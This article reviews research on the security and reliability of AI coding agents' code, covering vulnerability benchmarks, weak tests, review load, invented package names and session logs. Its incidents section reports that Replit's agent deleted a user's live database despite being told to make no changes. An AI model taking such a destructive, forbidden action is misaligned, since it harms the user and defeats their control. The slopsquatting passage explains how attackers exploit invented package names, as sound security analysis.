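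Academic researchers have tested both the function and the security of code written by agents that work in whole projects. For each of 186 features, Zhao and colleagues restored the version of the project from before a vulnerability was repaired and deleted the feature's code. A language model wrote a request that described what the code should do but gave no security guidance, and an agent then rebuilt the feature. The project's functional tests checked whether the feature worked, and the tests from the repair checked for the vulnerability. The researchers read all the security tests and revised those that would have rejected a different but equally safe solution.

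Of the 12 combinations of agents and models tested, the best was SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet. It wrote working code for 57% of the requests, but code that was also secure for only 11.8%, so about 79% of its working solutions were vulnerable.

Wu and colleagues extended this approach to seven programming languages and newer models. They chose 150 vulnerabilities, 115 of them public and 35 rebuilt by security experts from flaws in their companies' Java code. They turned each into three tasks for the agent: filling in a function, writing the missing files, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. Their security tests launch a known attack against the running program. Every security test also had to reject the vulnerable code with the lines of the repair pasted in as comments, to rule out tests that merely search the code for certain words.

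All six agents wrote mostly working code, but the highest share of tasks for which any of them wrote code that was both working and secure was 25.1%, by Claude Fable 5. No model solved more than 12% of the vulnerabilities in all three sizes of task, so an agent that avoids a flaw when it fills in a function may still introduce it when it writes the whole file.

In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report published a similar test, paid for by the security company Checkmarx, which said that it neither designed the test nor influenced the conclusions. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that Kabanov gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash 200 tasks from CyberSecEval, which consists of short pieces of code, and the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues. When security was not counted, the new models solved 83% to 95% of the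 tasks, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. But only 24% to 36% of the new models' answers both worked and were free of the flaw.

| Test | Who ran or paid for it | Tasks | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, best combination | Three US universities and the company HydroX AI | 186 | 57% | 11.8% |
| Wu and colleagues, six agents | National University of Singapore and Alibaba | 450 | 73.6–91.3% | 16.4–25.1% |
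| Kabanov, four models | Checkmarx | 200 | 83–95% | 24–36% |

In each row, most of the working code contains the flaw that the task was built to expose. The rise from 11.8% to 36% is not a trend, because the rows use different tasks and models.

### Objections to the security tests

These percentages don't estimate how often everyday code is vulnerable, because the researchers chose tasks in which a known flaw is possible. Many requests from developers, such as renaming a button, give no opportunity for one. Wu and colleagues also favored public vulnerabilities whose fixes changed many files and lines in large projects.

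In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to ordinary work. They ran Semgrep, a scanner that searches code for known insecure patterns, on the files changed in 203 Python tasks from the SWE-chat sessions. The changed files had at least one new warning in 22 tasks (11%), and at least one old warning disappeared in four. A warning is not a confirmed vulnerability, and the sample is small, but 11% is well below the 64% to 76% of answers in Kabanov's test that were insecure, did not work, or both.

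The benchmarks also provide little evidence about whether people would do better. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) puts agents in the exact situations in which human developers introduced vulnerabilities, and presents this as the fair test. The situations are real, but selecting tasks because a person got them wrong sets the human score to zero in advance. By that standard, the agent of Zhao and colleagues did better than the original programmers, who wrote a vulnerable version of all 186 features. A useful comparison would give the same requests to new developers who don't know that security is being tested.

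Scanners match patterns in code, so they can flag a line that the rest of the program makes harmless. Log injection is a likely example, because the software that writes the log may already neutralise line breaks, which a scanner that examines a single function would miss, so the 12.6% in Veracode's series may be too low. Scanners also miss flaws for which they have no pattern. Tests that carry out an attack rarely raise false alarms, but they cover only the attacks written into them, so code that passes may have other vulnerabilities.

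Veracode and Checkmarx sell products that find insecure code, so they benefit from alarming results. Vonk points out that Veracode's October post also concludes that a mid-range model with Veracode's scanner beats a top model without a scanner. However, the academic results are at least as bad, so commercial interest does not explain the gap between working and secure code. The academic studies also have company ties. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and descriptions for the benchmark on which Wu and colleagues then tested it, and it scored in the middle of the six models.

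### Vague or misspelled requests

The main comparisons in these studies use requests that clearly state what the code should do. They do not compare a clear request with a vague or misspelled version of it, so they offer only indirect evidence on whether imperfect requests make code less secure.

The benchmark by Wu and colleagues suggests that vaguer descriptions have no large effect on security. It has tasks of three sizes, with the most detailed descriptions for function tasks and the coarsest for tasks that rebuild part of a project. Larger tasks lowered the share of working code but not security. They also required more code, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of vagueness.

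By contrast, Einstein and colleagues took coding tasks directly from descriptions of known weaknesses and found that models wrote vulnerable code more often when they removed every mention of a vulnerability from the tasks. They suggest that models have learned to be careful with requests that look malicious. A simpler explanation is that mentioning the danger reminds the model to avoid it.

Typing errors probably matter little for security, because a request that never mentions security has no security information to damage. Missing information could matter more. If a developer says that the customer name comes from a public web form, the agent has a reason to distrust it, and a shorter request leaves that out. A vague request may also make an agent rely more on existing code, which lowers security if that code is unsafe, as Sun and colleagues found. Both predictions are easy to test with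 the method of Kim and colleagues, by removing one field at a time and running security tests as well as functional ones.

### Finding flaws and avoiding them

Models can identify many vulnerabilities that they still introduce by default when writing code. The agents that Sun and colleagues tested could usually name the flaw in their own code when asked to look for bugs. When asked why they had written the code that way, they pointed to similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. A model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence, but these explanations are consistent with the experiment, which varied only the surrounding code.

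Kabanov found the same gap within single runs. In several, a model described the exact defence in its planning notes and then left it out of the code. Lagonsin quotes a Checkmarx executive who calls this an execution gap, not a knowledge gap.

Part of the explanation may be that a review request supplies the requirement that the original request left out. An agent asked for a search function succeeds once the search works, even if it misses bugs that it would have to find to succeed at a review. This would also explain why stronger models have improved much more at ordinary coding than at security, since most coding benchmarks reward working code.

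Companies already sell flaw detection as a separate product. Anthropic released a limited preview of Claude Code Security, which scans a project for vulnerabilities and recommends fixes, in February 2026, according to CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis*. NYU professor Justin Cappos said in the university's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection* that such tools find and patch complex vulnerabilities better than expected, but that many AI-generated bug reports amount to "a lot of junk".

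A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model flagged five problems in the library of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. One was a new vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms. The curl project had used AI tools to check its code for months, so few flaws may have been left to find. The share of false alarms would probably be lower for a project that nobody has examined.

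### Security instructions and reviews

When a coding request leaves out security, the obvious remedy is to ask for it. Tony (2024), in *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation*, tested several kinds of prompts for secure code on three early models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 150 coding requests. The technique that reduced weaknesses most had the model criticise its own answer and then improve it.

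A general reminder to follow good security practice helps current models a little. In Kabanov's test, it raised the share of answers that were both working and secure by 1 to 8 percentage points on tasks in whole projects. Zhao and colleagues gave agents more specific help, either having them identify the likely type of vulnerability before writing the code or telling them the type. Both methods made the code more secure, but the share of working solutions fell by about 7 points, so the total gain was small. An agent that concentrates on preventing an attack may break the feature, for example by rejecting legitimate names that contain an apostrophe.

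More reasoning has had mixed effects. In Veracode's July data, models that reason at length before answering wrote secure code in 56% of cases, compared with 51% for other models. In Kabanov's test, asking models to reason harder did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions. Veracode compared different models on single functions, whereas Kabanov changed the instruction given to the same models.

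Separate steps worked better than reminders. In Kabanov's tests, 24% to 36% of answers were working and secure when the model only wrote the code. Requiring a threat model, a list of ways an attacker could abuse the feature, before any code was written raised this to 43% to 49%, and adding a security review afterwards raised it to 47% to 56%. The two steps together used four to five times as much computation as writing the code alone, and about half of the tasks still had no working and secure answer.

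### Scanner feedback and prompt hardening

SecureForge automates the search for a better security instruction. Einstein and colleagues first measured how well ordinary instructions work on 250 harmless Python coding tasks. Even when they asked the model for secure production code and told it which weaknesses to avoid, Semgrep found a flaw in 23% of the programs, and 12.7% of all programs both had a flaw and passed their functional tests.

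Einstein and colleagues had selected the pool these tasks come from because models wrote flawed code for them, so 23% is not the rate to expect in everyday use. The instructions were also weaker than their names suggest. The "Secure" instruction asks only for production code with debugging output switched off. A stronger version also tells the model to write secure code and that a scanner will check it for known weaknesses.

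SecureForge then builds an instruction for a particular model in three steps:

1. A language model writes coding tasks from public descriptions of 25 common weaknesses and removes every mention of an attack. The software keeps the tasks for which the tested model writes code that Semgrep flags.
2. A language model rephrases each task again and again. If the current version leads to flawed code with probability p and the new version with probability q, the software accepts the new version with probability q / p, or always if q is larger than p.
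3. The tested model writes code for these tasks. Another model reads Semgrep's warnings and rewrites the standing instructions, and the software keeps the versions that produce fewer flaws.

The rule in step 2 is Metropolis–Hastings, a standard sampling method. For example, if the current task leads to flawed code 40% of the time and a new version does so 20% of the time, the software accepts the new version in half of cases. Tasks that often cause flaws therefore appear more often, but the collection still moves away from the starting tasks and becomes more varied than simple rephrasing would make it.

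On new tasks, the resulting instructions reduced flaws by up to 48%, depending on the model, while the share of programs that passed their functional tests stayed about the same. On the 203 tasks from SWE-chat, which were not used to write the instructions, the share of programs that passed the tests without a warning rose by up to 13.5%. The process costs about $150 per model and needs no access to the model's parameters, so it works with closed models. Instructions written for one model may not help another.

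Semgrep both guided the instructions and graded the results, so some of the improvement may come from code that avoids Semgrep's patterns without being safer. A test with simulated attacks, like those of Wu and colleagues, would show whether the code is safer.

A scanner can also check each program as the model writes it. Einstein and colleagues sent the line numbers of Semgrep's warnings back to the model and had it try again, up to 36 times. A few attempts with the SecureForge instructions removed more warnings than 30 attempts with the ordinary instructions. The loop ends when the scanner reports no warnings, so it cannot remove a flaw that the scanner does not recognise.

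The SecureForge instructions reduced almost every kind of flaw. The exceptions were code injection, where a program runs text from a visitor as code, and missing authentication, where a program performs a sensitive action without checking who asked for it. Einstein and colleagues suspect that authentication requires design decisions that a single file cannot contain. Similarly, a scanner could check how the customer search function above builds its query but not who is allowed to call it, so the assistant would have to ask the developer.

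## How faulty code passes tests and review and reaches users

Scanners and security reviews can catch security flaws in an assistant's code before it reaches users, and similar checks can catch ordinary bugs. Each check misses some faults, and the growing volume of generated code makes more work for human reviewers.

### The path of one defect

Suppose an agent answers "Server crashes on empty input, fix it" by making the server treat an empty body as an import of zero records. The developer wanted an error. Months later, a customer's export program breaks and starts sending an empty file every night. The server reports success each time, and nobody notices that the customer's data has stopped arriving. Something could have stopped this defect at each step:

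1. Suggestion: The developer could read the patch, or the agent could state its assumption. Developers discard part of what agents write at this point.
2. Tests: A test that posts an empty body and expects status 400 would fail. The project probably has no such test, since nobody had planned for this input.
3. Review: A second person reads the pull request before it becomes part of the project. A reviewer who knows the customers could ask why an empty file counts as a success.
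4. Merge: The change joins the main version of the code. The project can run all its tests again on the combined code and refuse any change that nobody has approved.
5. Dependency: Other programs that use this code pick up the new version. Programs that stay on an older version are safe until someone updates them.
6. Release: The company installs the new version for its customers. It can start with a few of them and watch the number of imported records.

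This example uses invented numbers to show what happens when a team's output grows but its checks stay the same. The team makes 100 changes a month, and 10% of them are faulty when written. Tests stop half of the faults, review stops two fifths of the rest, and a gradual release stops a third of what remains.

| | Before | Output doubles | Output doubles, review catches half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
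| Changes per month | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Faulty when written | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Left after tests | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Left after review | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Reach users | 2 | 4 | 5.3 |

In the middle column, every check works as well as before and 2% of changes still reach users with a fault, but users meet twice as many faults. To get back to two a month, the tests would have to stop 75% of faults instead of 50%. With N changes, a fault rate d and checks that stop the shares c₁, c₂ and c₃, the number of faults that reach users is

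N × d × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × (1 − c₃)

The formula assumes that each check catches the same share of faults regardless of what earlier checks removed. In practice, later checks probably catch a smaller share, because faults that survive the tests tend to be subtle and reviewers may miss them too.

### Why passing tests does not make a patch correct

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, call a patch plausible if it passes a given set of tests. A correct patch must work in every situation that the requirement covers, but a finite set of tests checks only some of them.

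In their work on UTBoost, Yu and colleagues describe a request to make a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. The benchmark's test contained missing values in both. One agent's patch removed missing values from each input separately, so if only x had one, the inputs ended up with different lengths and the function stopped with an error.

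UTBoost finds such cases by having a model write more tests and running them on both the agent's patch and the project's own fix. People then check the cases where the results differ. Yu and colleagues found 36 tasks with inadequate tests in two subsets of SWE-bench. On the 26 of these in SWE-bench Verified, 15.7% of the patches that had passed were wrong. They also found that the program that reads the test logs misread a test's name when a log entry ran over two lines. Fixing this exposed another 79 wrong patches on Verified.

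An older analysis, *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, 2025), compared 251 passing patches by a GPT-4-based agent with the developers' own fixes. Of these patches, 24.70% were incorrect, incomplete or in unrelated code, and passed because the tests were weak. For another 33.47%, the issue or its comments contained the fix or a strong hint. Removing both groups lowered the agent's resolution rate from 12.47% to 4.58%. This drop is somewhat too large, because 12.47% corresponds to 286 issues, while the 251 patches correspond to 10.9%.

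When an issue already suggests the fix, a model that copies it looks more skilled than it is, but the patch may still be correct and work for the developer. A weak test, by contrast, lets faulty code through.

The tests have not become stricter with newer models. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, written by 30 leading agents, and strengthened the tests in two stages. A model first wrote tests for lines that the fix affects but no test had run. It then wrote deliberately wrong patches, and the researchers added a test to reject each one that passed.

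The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.78%, and lowered the top agent's resolution rate from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the web framework Django had to pass a database password to another program through a channel that accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret". Twenty-five patches passed that test but fail when the password is a number.

Some of those 2,184 rejections may be unfair, because tests derived from a project's fix can be too strict. According to Wu, Feng and colleagues, *SWE-ABS* found such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks and revised or removed them before counting rejections.

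PatchDiff, another audit that Wu, Feng and colleagues discuss, shows how hard it is to judge whether a passing patch is correct. It covered 877 patches, written by three systems, that had passed the benchmark's selected tests. Running all of each project's tests exposed 68 faulty patches. Generated tests flagged 260 patches that behaved differently from the project's fix. People examined 77 of these, judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and were uncertain about the other 51.

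The harder SWE-bench Pro also has weak tests. In its audit, OpenAI had engineers and investigating agents look for tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose such tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so for 4.1%.

A developer who relies on a project's existing tests has less protection than these benchmarks offer. Each SWE-bench task comes with at least one test that a person wrote for that fix. In daily work, somebody still has to write that test, and often the agent does.

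### Tests that share the code's mistake

An agent that has misread a request can put the same misreading into its test. In the server example, it would write a test that posts an empty body and expects the server to report success. The test passes, and a reviewer may take it as evidence that somebody wanted this behaviour.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) compared tests written before and after faulty code, using five models that included GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model wrote ten programs for every task in three benchmarks. The researchers kept one wrong program per task and excluded programs that crashed or failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, so the remaining faults were subtle. Tests that the models wrote before any code detected 25% of the faults, and tests they wrote after the faulty code detected about 14%. Instructing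 the model to reason step by step made no difference.

The ratio is more informative than the 25% itself, which is not a general detection rate because the study left out easy faults. In the invented example with doubled output, the same proportional loss would reduce the share of faults that tests stop from 50% to 28% and raise the number that reach users each month from four to almost six.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports a stronger version of the problem, in which only 2.98% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. Many of the others checked for the buggy behaviour as if it were correct. The 2.98% is a share of tests and the 14% is a share of faults, so the two can't be compared directly.

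Letting an agent revise its patch until its own tests pass has a mixed effect. Wu, Feng and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, in which the final patches were checked against tests the models never saw.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the generated tests at first | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
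| Passed the generated tests after revision | 251 | 198 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 64 (25.5%) | 71 (35.9%) |

Revision raised the number of patches that passed both sets of tests from 179 to 187 for Claude and from 118 to 127 for GPT-4o. But it added even more patches that only looked correct, so a passing result became a weaker sign of correctness.

Some tests do not check whether a change does what it was meant to do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' attempts to make programs faster. In most of the fixes that projects accepted, the added tests also passed on the old, slow code. Of 30 accepted fixes measured closely, 8 made the program slower at one of three workload sizes, and 14 changed the program's behavior in ways the description did not mention.

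A developer can catch a test that checks nothing in seconds by first running it on the old code, where it should fail. This does not catch a misread request. The old server crashes on an empty body, so a test that expects success and a test that expects status 400 both fail. To catch the misreading, a developer has to supply or approve the expected result, or have another session write the tests from the request without seeing the code. The code cannot influence that session, but if the request is vague, the model may misread it the same way again.

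### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A project's maintainers may reject patches that pass its tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often this happens. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. For comparison, they reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%.

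Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when tests did. Some patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others were wordy or ignored the project's standards. A wordy patch can still work, so a rejected patch was not necessarily faulty.

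METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what models can do. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would get comments and try again. Better instructions might also solve many of the quality problems. However, the maintainers did not count missing tests against the agents, which made the comparison more lenient. Other benchmarks now address the same question, including FrontierCode, for which Cognition had open-source maintainers write the tasks. The METR results suggest that careful human review stops many problems that tests miss, but it takes time.

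### Review when output doubles

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company met its target in the tenth month.

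| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a person commented in review | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

AI probably caused some of the increase, but not necessarily all of it, because developers chose when to start using the tools and other things changed at the company in the same months. He and colleagues estimate that adopting the tools and continuing to use them multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. They found little sign that developers had split their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines.

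The number of pull requests at the company rose by a factor of 3.1, partly because more people were contributing, while the number of reviewers rose by a factor of 1.5. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. Combined with the review rates, these figures imply that for every 100 pull requests before, 11 of them without human review, there were later about 310, about 99 of them without human review. Unreviewed changes grew roughly ninefold, although reviewers did more work in total. About half of all pull requests got an approval without a comment, both before and after.

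The share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) declined slightly. This fits the middle column of the example above. If the team in that example reverts half of the faulty changes that reach users, it makes one revert per 100 changes before and two per 200 after, which is 1% both times.

Public projects show a similar change in reviewing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that had no trace of AI use. The rate for those with a trace was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, the number of review comments per line had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate on AI-assisted pull requests and to 46% on the others, so reviewers were reading all code less closely or at least commenting on it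 less.

AI reviewers don't get tired, and models can often find flaws in code when asked. But they share a weakness with generated tests, because a model that sees only the server patch can't know that the developer wanted an error. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 randomly chosen developers. Those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume, though developers did say it helped with quality and speed. The people who struggle most may be the first to adopt such tools, which would hide a benefit.

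### Faults that reverts do not count

A flat revert rate is weak evidence of stable quality. In the rates that He and colleagues report, each revert is attributed to the developer who wrote it, not to the change it undid. If one developer's AI-written change breaks the server and a colleague undoes it, the revert counts towards the colleague. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, but the total number of pull requests grew faster.

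Teams also often repair a fault with another change and leave the original in place. At the company, the number of bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to open a new feature, which is mild evidence that the additional fixes were not repairing AI-written code. Measures of repairs also miss faults that nobody has noticed, such as the one in the server that reports success every night.

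Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 public GitHub projects between May 2025 and May 2026. They identified code written by agents from the signatures that tools leave in commits, which are saved sets of changes with the author's name. They then checked whether a later commit changed or removed each line and sorted those later commits by purpose.

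Developers and agents changed agent-written lines about as often as human-written ones overall, but made corrective changes to agent-written lines 49% more often (95% interval 5% to 112%). Bug fixes accounted for nearly all of this difference. In absolute terms, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones after 180 days. People made more than half of the bug fixes to agents' code.

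For reverts, the estimate was 42% higher, but its interval runs from 43% lower to 254% higher, so reverts alone would not have shown a clear difference. This may be why the public projects look worse than the company. The human-written group probably also contains code that people copied from a chatbot without a signature, which would make the true difference larger.

Agent-written commits also had 14% more security warnings per changed line from the scanner Semgrep, and their rate of serious warnings was 51% higher. They had 10% more warnings about known flaws in outside packages per changed line of the files that list those packages.

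The maintenance burden of agents' code relative to human code was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review. This association is weak, since all six project characteristics in the model together explained 6% of the differences between projects. The burden counts every later change to a line, including new features, so it is not a measure of faults.

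### From merged code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, and compared how the two changed. This avoids comparing AI users with present-day developers who may use AI privately.

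With all three kinds of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone), the number of commits rose by 180%. The increase was smaller at each later stage:

| Measure of output | Compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects a developer works on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

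Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which every stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, such as reviewing. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. That is low. In a standard formula with this elasticity, and with equal weights that are invented here, output Y depends on generated code X and human effort H as follows:

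```
Y = (0.5 / X^3 + 0.5 / H^3)^(-1/3)

X = 1,        H = 1:   Y = 1.00
X = 2,        H = 1:   Y = 1.21
X unlimited,  H = 1:   Y = 1.26
```

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and no amount of further code raises it by more than 26% unless people also do more work.

One release can contain any number of changes, so the small increase in releases doesn't show that reviewers are holding back most of the new code. If pull requests rise to 2.5 times and releases to 1.3 times their former number, each release contains nearly twice as many pull requests as before. This is a rough ratio of averages, and not every pull request ends up in a release. Larger releases can make it harder to find the change that caused a fault.

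The study measures quality only indirectly, through how much people use the apps. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose in most cases, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The data also exclude software that companies build for internal use.

### Package names that models invent

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made code that other people publish in public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Usually the installation fails and the developer or agent looks for another package. But anyone can register an unclaimed name, so an attacker who learns which names models invent can publish a harmful package under one of them, and the next developer or agent to follow the model's advice installs it. This attack is called slopsquatting. Tests may not reveal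 it, because the harmful package can also work as the model described.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five leading models of 2026 on 199,840 coding requests and checked the package names in their answers against live package registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the names did not exist, about the same as for commercial models in 2024, and between 2.2% and 3.4% of the answers contained such a name. All five models produced 104 of the same nonexistent names, so an attacker who registers one does not need to know which model a victim uses.

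An invented package name can become a trap only if someone registers it, and about 1% of the names had been registered within six months. A list of the names had been accidentally public for that long, but published names were registered no more often than unpublished ones. There is still a real risk, because at least 23 names that the models suggest once belonged to malware that the registries later removed, and someone registered one invented name with malware after the test.

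Invented package names are easy to miscount. An earlier version of the same study counted 26 correct names as inventions, because the name a program uses to load a package can differ from its name in the registry. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a smaller test of models that run on a developer's own computer, flagged 21.7% of 823 package names, but half of the flagged names existed and only looked suspicious. About 11% of the 823 were missing from the registry, more than twice the rate of the leading models.

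A person who adds a package by hand may look at its age, author and number of users. An agent with permission to install packages can skip this check without anyone noticing. A team can restore the check by letting agents install only from an approved list, or by requiring approval for each new package. Confirming that a package exists does not stop the attack, because the attack only works when the package exists.

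### Vulnerabilities and failures traced to AI-written code

The Vibe Security Radar, a project at Georgia Tech, looks for published vulnerabilities caused by AI-written code. For each flaw in public vulnerability databases, it finds the commit that fixed the flaw and traces the history of the fixed lines back to the commit that introduced it. If that earlier commit has the signature of an AI tool, such as a co-author line or a bot's address, AI agents investigate whether the generated code caused the flaw.

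This method undercounts because many developers remove the signature or paste in code that never had one, and because it misses flaws that nobody has found or published. Tools that sign their commits by default will appear more often than those that don't, so the counts can't rank assistants by safety. A rising count may be partly due to more people using such tools.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, had said publicly that AI wrote all of the code. In February, the security company Wiz reported that anyone could read and change the site's database, which contained about 1.5 million access keys and 35,000 email addresses. The web pages included a key to the database, which is normal for this kind of database if rules limit what each visitor may see, but the site had no such rules. A human programmer could have made the same mistake,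 and functional tests tend to miss this kind of omission.

An agent with access to a live system can cause damage without any of the six steps above. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. No test or review could have stopped the deletion, because the agent never proposed it as a change. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

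Nobody has established that AI-written code caused the outages of November 2026, which affected Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and US air traffic, among others. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the companies and the government had found no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack, and Microsoft said that AI was not the reason for its outage. The article does describe an indirect connection, which is that organisations are hurrying to repair flaws that AI has found, and a hurried repair can break a system. The US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to such a repair.

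## Reliability in everyday use

Reviews, reverts and releases describe code after a developer has accepted it. Logs of coding sessions cover the work before that, when an assistant can be reliable in at least four ways: it can finish the task, write code that the developer keeps, need little correction, and do no harm. A session can go well in some of these ways and badly in others. Suppose a developer writes "Server crashes on empty input, fix it", and the agent adds 40 lines that report an empty import as a success. The developer replies "no, return a 400", and the agent replaces 30 of those lines with 20 new ones. The agent finished the task and broke nothing, but the developer had to correct it once and kept only half of the 60 lines it wrote.

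### Four measures from the same sessions

SWE-chat, the collection that supplied the real requests for Kim and colleagues, has data on all four. Baumann and colleagues published it in April 2026 and released a larger version in September, with almost 18,000 sessions by 589 users in more than 700 public projects. The table gives the September results. Vibe coding here means the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines, which happened in 41% of sessions. In 25% of sessions, people wrote all the committed code and used the agent for other tasks, such as explaining code. The figures on pushback and clarification cover only Claude Code.

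| Meaning of "reliable" | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task finished | Sessions that a language model scored at 50 or more out of 100 | 87.5% |
| Code kept | Agent-written lines that reached a commit | 59.4% |
| Little effort | Prompts on which users interrupted the agent or pushed back | 50.2% |
| Little effort | Turns in which the agent asked for clarification | about 3% |
| No harm | New scanner findings per 1,000 lines, vibe coding | 0.47 |
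| No harm | New scanner findings per 1,000 lines, human-only code | 0.12 |

To measure how much agent-written code survives, Baumann and colleagues replayed each agent's edits in order, labelled every line with its author, and compared the result with the commit. Of all the code the agents wrote, 59.4% survived, or 65.4% if lines the agents later replaced are excluded. In the server example, the first measure gives 50% and the second 100%, because the agent removed the lines that the developer had rejected. The second measure therefore leaves out corrections that developers make by prompt.

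Developers deleted 29.8% of the agents' lines before committing. Some of that code may have been useful, such as a throwaway script that reproduces a crash. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand and found that 92 had no counterpart in the commit. The 29.8% figure covers only the 47.7% of sessions that they could match clearly to committed lines. The logging tool also does not capture sessions whose output the developer abandoned entirely, so the true deletion rate is probably higher.

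Baumann and colleagues got the scanner findings by running Semgrep on each project before and after every commit. The vibe-coded commits had about one new finding per 2,100 lines, and the human-only ones had about one per 8,300. A single rule produced a third of all findings. It flags automated jobs on GitHub that refer to outside code by a version label, because the label's owner can later point it at different code. That weakness is real but much less serious than an SQL injection, and people who vibe-code new projects may simply create more of these job files.

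The comparison may also make human code look safer than it is. The overall rate was 0.13, barely above the human-only rate. If this figure pools the same commits, the vibe-coded ones supplied at most about 6% of the lines, despite making up 41% of the sessions. Human-only commits must then have added a huge number of lines, some of which may come from generated or copied files. Such files would lower the human-only rate if they rarely trigger warnings. Xia and Miller, who also used Semgrep, found a far smaller gap of 14% per changed line.

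Code survival and scanner findings don't measure whether an assistant's explanations are correct. A developer who acts on a wrong explanation may write a bug that the logs record as human-written. Understanding existing code is the most common specific purpose of prompts in SWE-chat (18.2% of prompts). *RubberDuckBench* (Mohammad, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, mostly from 2025, on 15 questions about real projects. The best, Grok 4, earned 69% of the points, and on average 58% of a model's answers contained a false statement. No model answered more than two questions fully correctly in every trial, although the marking also deducted points for leaving out relevant facts. The test is small, and newer models would probably do better.

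### High success scores and frequent corrections

Developers objected in about half of their prompts, yet 87.5% of sessions scored 50 or more. Both can be true because 50 is a low bar. The scoring model was instructed to give 50 to 69 when the agent made meaningful progress but left a significant part unfinished or a known defect in place, and 70 or more only when it reached the main goal. The average score was 73.2.

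The instructions also require the model to give heavy weight to how the session ended. The server session would score well because the developer eventually got the right behaviour, even though one of the two prompts was an objection.

The two figures also differ because the success rate gives every session equal weight, while the pushback rate counts prompts, most of which come from long sessions. Suppose nine developers each send two prompts and are satisfied, while a tenth sends 42 and objects in 30 of them. Half of the 60 prompts then contain objections, though nine of the ten sessions have none.

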